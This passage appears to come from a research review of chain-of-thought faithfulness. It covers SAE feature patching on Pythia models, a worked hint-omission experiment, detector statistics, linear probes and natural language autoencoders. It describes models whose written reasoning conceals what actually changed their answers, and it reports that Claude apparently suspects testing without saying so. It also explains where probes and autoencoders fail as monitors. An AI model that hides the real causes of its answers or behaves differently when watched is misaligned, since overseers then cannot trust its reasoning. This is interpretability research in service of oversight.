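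The researchers conclude that a chain doesn't always mention the features that matter. But the 0.67 is for the whole set of shared features, which averaged 57 per layer for this model on LogiQA, so it doesn't show that these two mattered. A person explaining the answer wouldn't mention that the passage contained Chinese names either. Calling an omission unfaithful requires a standard for which causes an explanation should mention.

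### Moving features from one run to another

Removing features tests whether an answer depends on them. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, instead inserted features from a run with a chain-of-thought prompt into a run without one. They used GSM8K problems and two general language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. The chain-of-thought prompt contained three worked examples followed by the problem, and the other prompt contained only the problem.

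They trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, on activations at the last token of the input after layer 2. Then they replaced K feature strengths in the plain run with the strengths from the other run, decoded the result into an activation, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer changed.

In Pythia-2.8B, moving just two features raised the answer's log-probability by more than 2.5 with a smaller dictionary and more than 3.2 with a larger one. If these are natural logarithms, a gain of 2.5 makes the answer about 12 times as likely, but it can still be very unlikely. In Pythia-70M, moving features brought no reliable gain and often made the correct answer less likely. The paper concludes that chain-of-thought prompting makes reasoning more faithful, but only in large enough models.

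However, randomly chosen features often worked better than those that differed most between the runs. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the useful information is spread over many features. There are at least two other possible explanations:

- **Reconstruction.** The edited run receives an activation decoded by the SAE. If the researchers compared it with a run on the original activation, the decoding itself may have caused some of the gain. The gain appeared with two features and didn't grow with more, which fits this explanation. A run with decoding but no moved features would test it.
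- **Mismatched dictionaries.** Wang and colleagues point out that activations from two separately trained SAEs aren't directly comparable, so moving strengths between them could amount to a random edit.

The evidence for a size threshold is also weak. It comes from only two models, and layer 2 is a third of the way through Pythia-70M but only a sixteenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B.

The experiment provides little evidence about distilled reasoning models. Neither Pythia model was trained on long chains of thought. "Chain of thought" here means worked examples in the prompt, and the recorded activation apparently comes before the model has written anything. The researchers note that they don't trace effects through the reasoning process. A feature that makes the right answer more likely also doesn't show that a written explanation of that answer is true.

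### A hint that the student leaves out

Suppose the 8B student gets a multiple-choice question with the sentence "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B." It compares the options for 2,000 tokens, concludes that B is correct, and never mentions the professor. It chooses B in 20% of runs without the hint and 80% with it (the token count and percentages are invented).

The researcher would first use other questions to find a feature for someone else's opinion about the answer. It should be active for differently worded hints and inactive when a professor appears in a story. The researcher would then have the student write many new chains with the feature removed throughout. If the share of B answers fell from 80% to 30%, the feature would account for 50 points of the hint's 60-point effect. Since the text doesn't mention the hint, that would be good evidence that the chain leaves out a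 cause of the answer.

Several innocent explanations would have to be excluded first.

| Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The feature is active only because the model has read the hint. | Compare its activity in runs where the hint changed the answer and runs where it didn't. |
| The feature represents option B and not the professor's opinion. | Move the hint to option C, and remove the feature from unhinted runs that end in B. |
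| Removing any strong feature would disturb the answer. | Remove unrelated features of equal strength. |
| The chain mentions the hint in other words. | Have readers look for phrases like "the expert view". |
| The hint led the student to a good argument for B. | Give the argument to the student without the hint and see whether it still chooses B. |

Under the last explanation, the chain would be only partly faithful. The argument would have contributed to the answer, but the chain would still leave out what led the student to generate that argument. This would be the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues saw signs of in the 14B student.

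The timing of the removal matters for the same reason. If the hint influenced which facts the student wrote at token 300, those facts may be enough to produce B at token 2,000. Removing the feature only at the end would then change nothing, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the hint had no effect. Comparing two experiments helps avoid this mistake. In the first, the student writes a new chain with the feature removed from the start. In the second, the researcher keeps the old chain and removes the feature only when the student answers. If only the first changes the answer, the hint acted through the words the student wrote.

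This example is easier than most real cases because the researcher planted the hint. The researcher could see its effect more easily by deleting it from the prompt, which doesn't require an SAE. Features would be most useful for detecting influences that nobody suspects, but in those cases the researcher has no hinted and unhinted questions to compare when looking for the right feature.

### Using features as a warning

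The best argument for features is that they can serve as warnings without proving whether a chain is faithful. If a feature is more active in chains that conceal an influence, people can use it to choose which chains to examine more closely, even if its label is slightly wrong and the SAE misses much of the activation.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 chains omit something that changed the answer, and a feature flags 30 of these and 38 of the other 950. Then 44% of the flagged chains omit something that changed the answer, compared with 5% of all chains. A researcher could resample the 68 flagged chains, or rerun them with parts of the prompt removed, using a fraction of the compute needed to test all 1,000.

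A flag is sound partial evidence that a chain of thought conceals an influence, but a missing flag doesn't show that any given chain is faithful. Of the 932 chains without a flag, 20 still conceal an influence, so a missing flag lowers the risk of concealment from 5% to about 2%.

The benefit also depends on rates that someone would have to measure on new kinds of hint. A feature that responds to mentions of professors might miss an answer key hidden in the prompt's metadata. Since a warning needs only a correlation, simpler detectors trained for the purpose are an alternative to the feature.

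### Probes

The simplest such detector is a linear probe, which computes a score w · x + b from an activation x. Training chooses w and b so that the score separates two labelled groups, such as chains that conceal a hint and chains that acknowledge it. Wang and colleagues report that Occhipinti and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to distinguish faithful from unfaithful chains of thought. Shen and colleagues (2026) use a different detector, which compares the circuits traced inside the model with its written reasoning.

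A probe can use any direction in the activation, including those missing from an SAE's dictionary. But it needs labelled examples, so it can detect only the kinds of unfaithfulness that someone has already collected. It may also learn something that is merely correlated with unfaithfulness. Yuan and colleagues' error probe for the 7B student, for instance, may have learned to detect hard problems. A probe for concealed hints could do the same, because hints probably change answers more often on hard questions. Comparing the probe's outputs on different chains for the same question would show whether it does.

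### Descriptions in words

A newer method has a language model describe an activation in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a model for this. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description z. The second, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises the average of

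‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors. Before this, both learn from summaries of the preceding text written by Claude Opus 4.5, since otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. The finished autoencoders explain 60–80% of the variance.

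*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people label SAE features by inspecting them after training, whereas in a natural language autoencoder an English description takes the place of the code. This description is easier to compare with a chain of thought because both are text. In the hint example, a description of the activation just before the answer might mention deference to an expert, even if no one had looked for such a feature.

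Some evidence suggests that the descriptions reflect information the model uses. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, then rebuilt activations from both versions. When they steered the model with the difference between them, "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time.

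Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for cases in which Claude suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this. The descriptions mentioned this suspicion more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. Accurate descriptions would be expected to show this pattern, but nobody can observe the suspicion itself. Anthropic likewise says in *natural language autoencoders*, its shorter account for general readers, that it can't directly check whether a description is accurate.

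Some descriptions are demonstrably wrong. They can mention a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur over neighbouring tokens are more reliable. But an invented detail could be a serious problem when judging a chain of thought. For example, a description that mentions a professor's opinion when the prompt contains none would make a faithful chain look unfaithful.

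Good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) tested the method in an artificial setting where the truth was known, and the two copies developed private codes, meaning false wording that the reconstructor still relied on. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a related result by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. His descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Text can identify an activation without describing it, as a serial number would.

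A better test uses facts that the researchers know and the model doesn't state. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) takes this approach with Qwen3-8B. One of its tasks is to identify the native language of people who wrote essays in English. The researchers also ask the model directly, in 32 phrasings, to check whether it will state the answer.

The same design would suit the hint problem. One would collect chains that never mention the hint and count how often the descriptions refer to the model following it. The count should be much higher when the hint changed the answer than when it didn't. Without that comparison, the descriptions might only reflect the presence of a hint in the prompt.

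Running this test on the 8B student would probably require training a new autoencoder. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an autoencoder trained on one model can also describe lightly fine-tuned versions of it, with a noticeable loss of reconstruction quality only in the largest model they tried. But distillation changed the student much more than light fine-tuning would, so an autoencoder trained on Llama-3.1-8B may not work on it.
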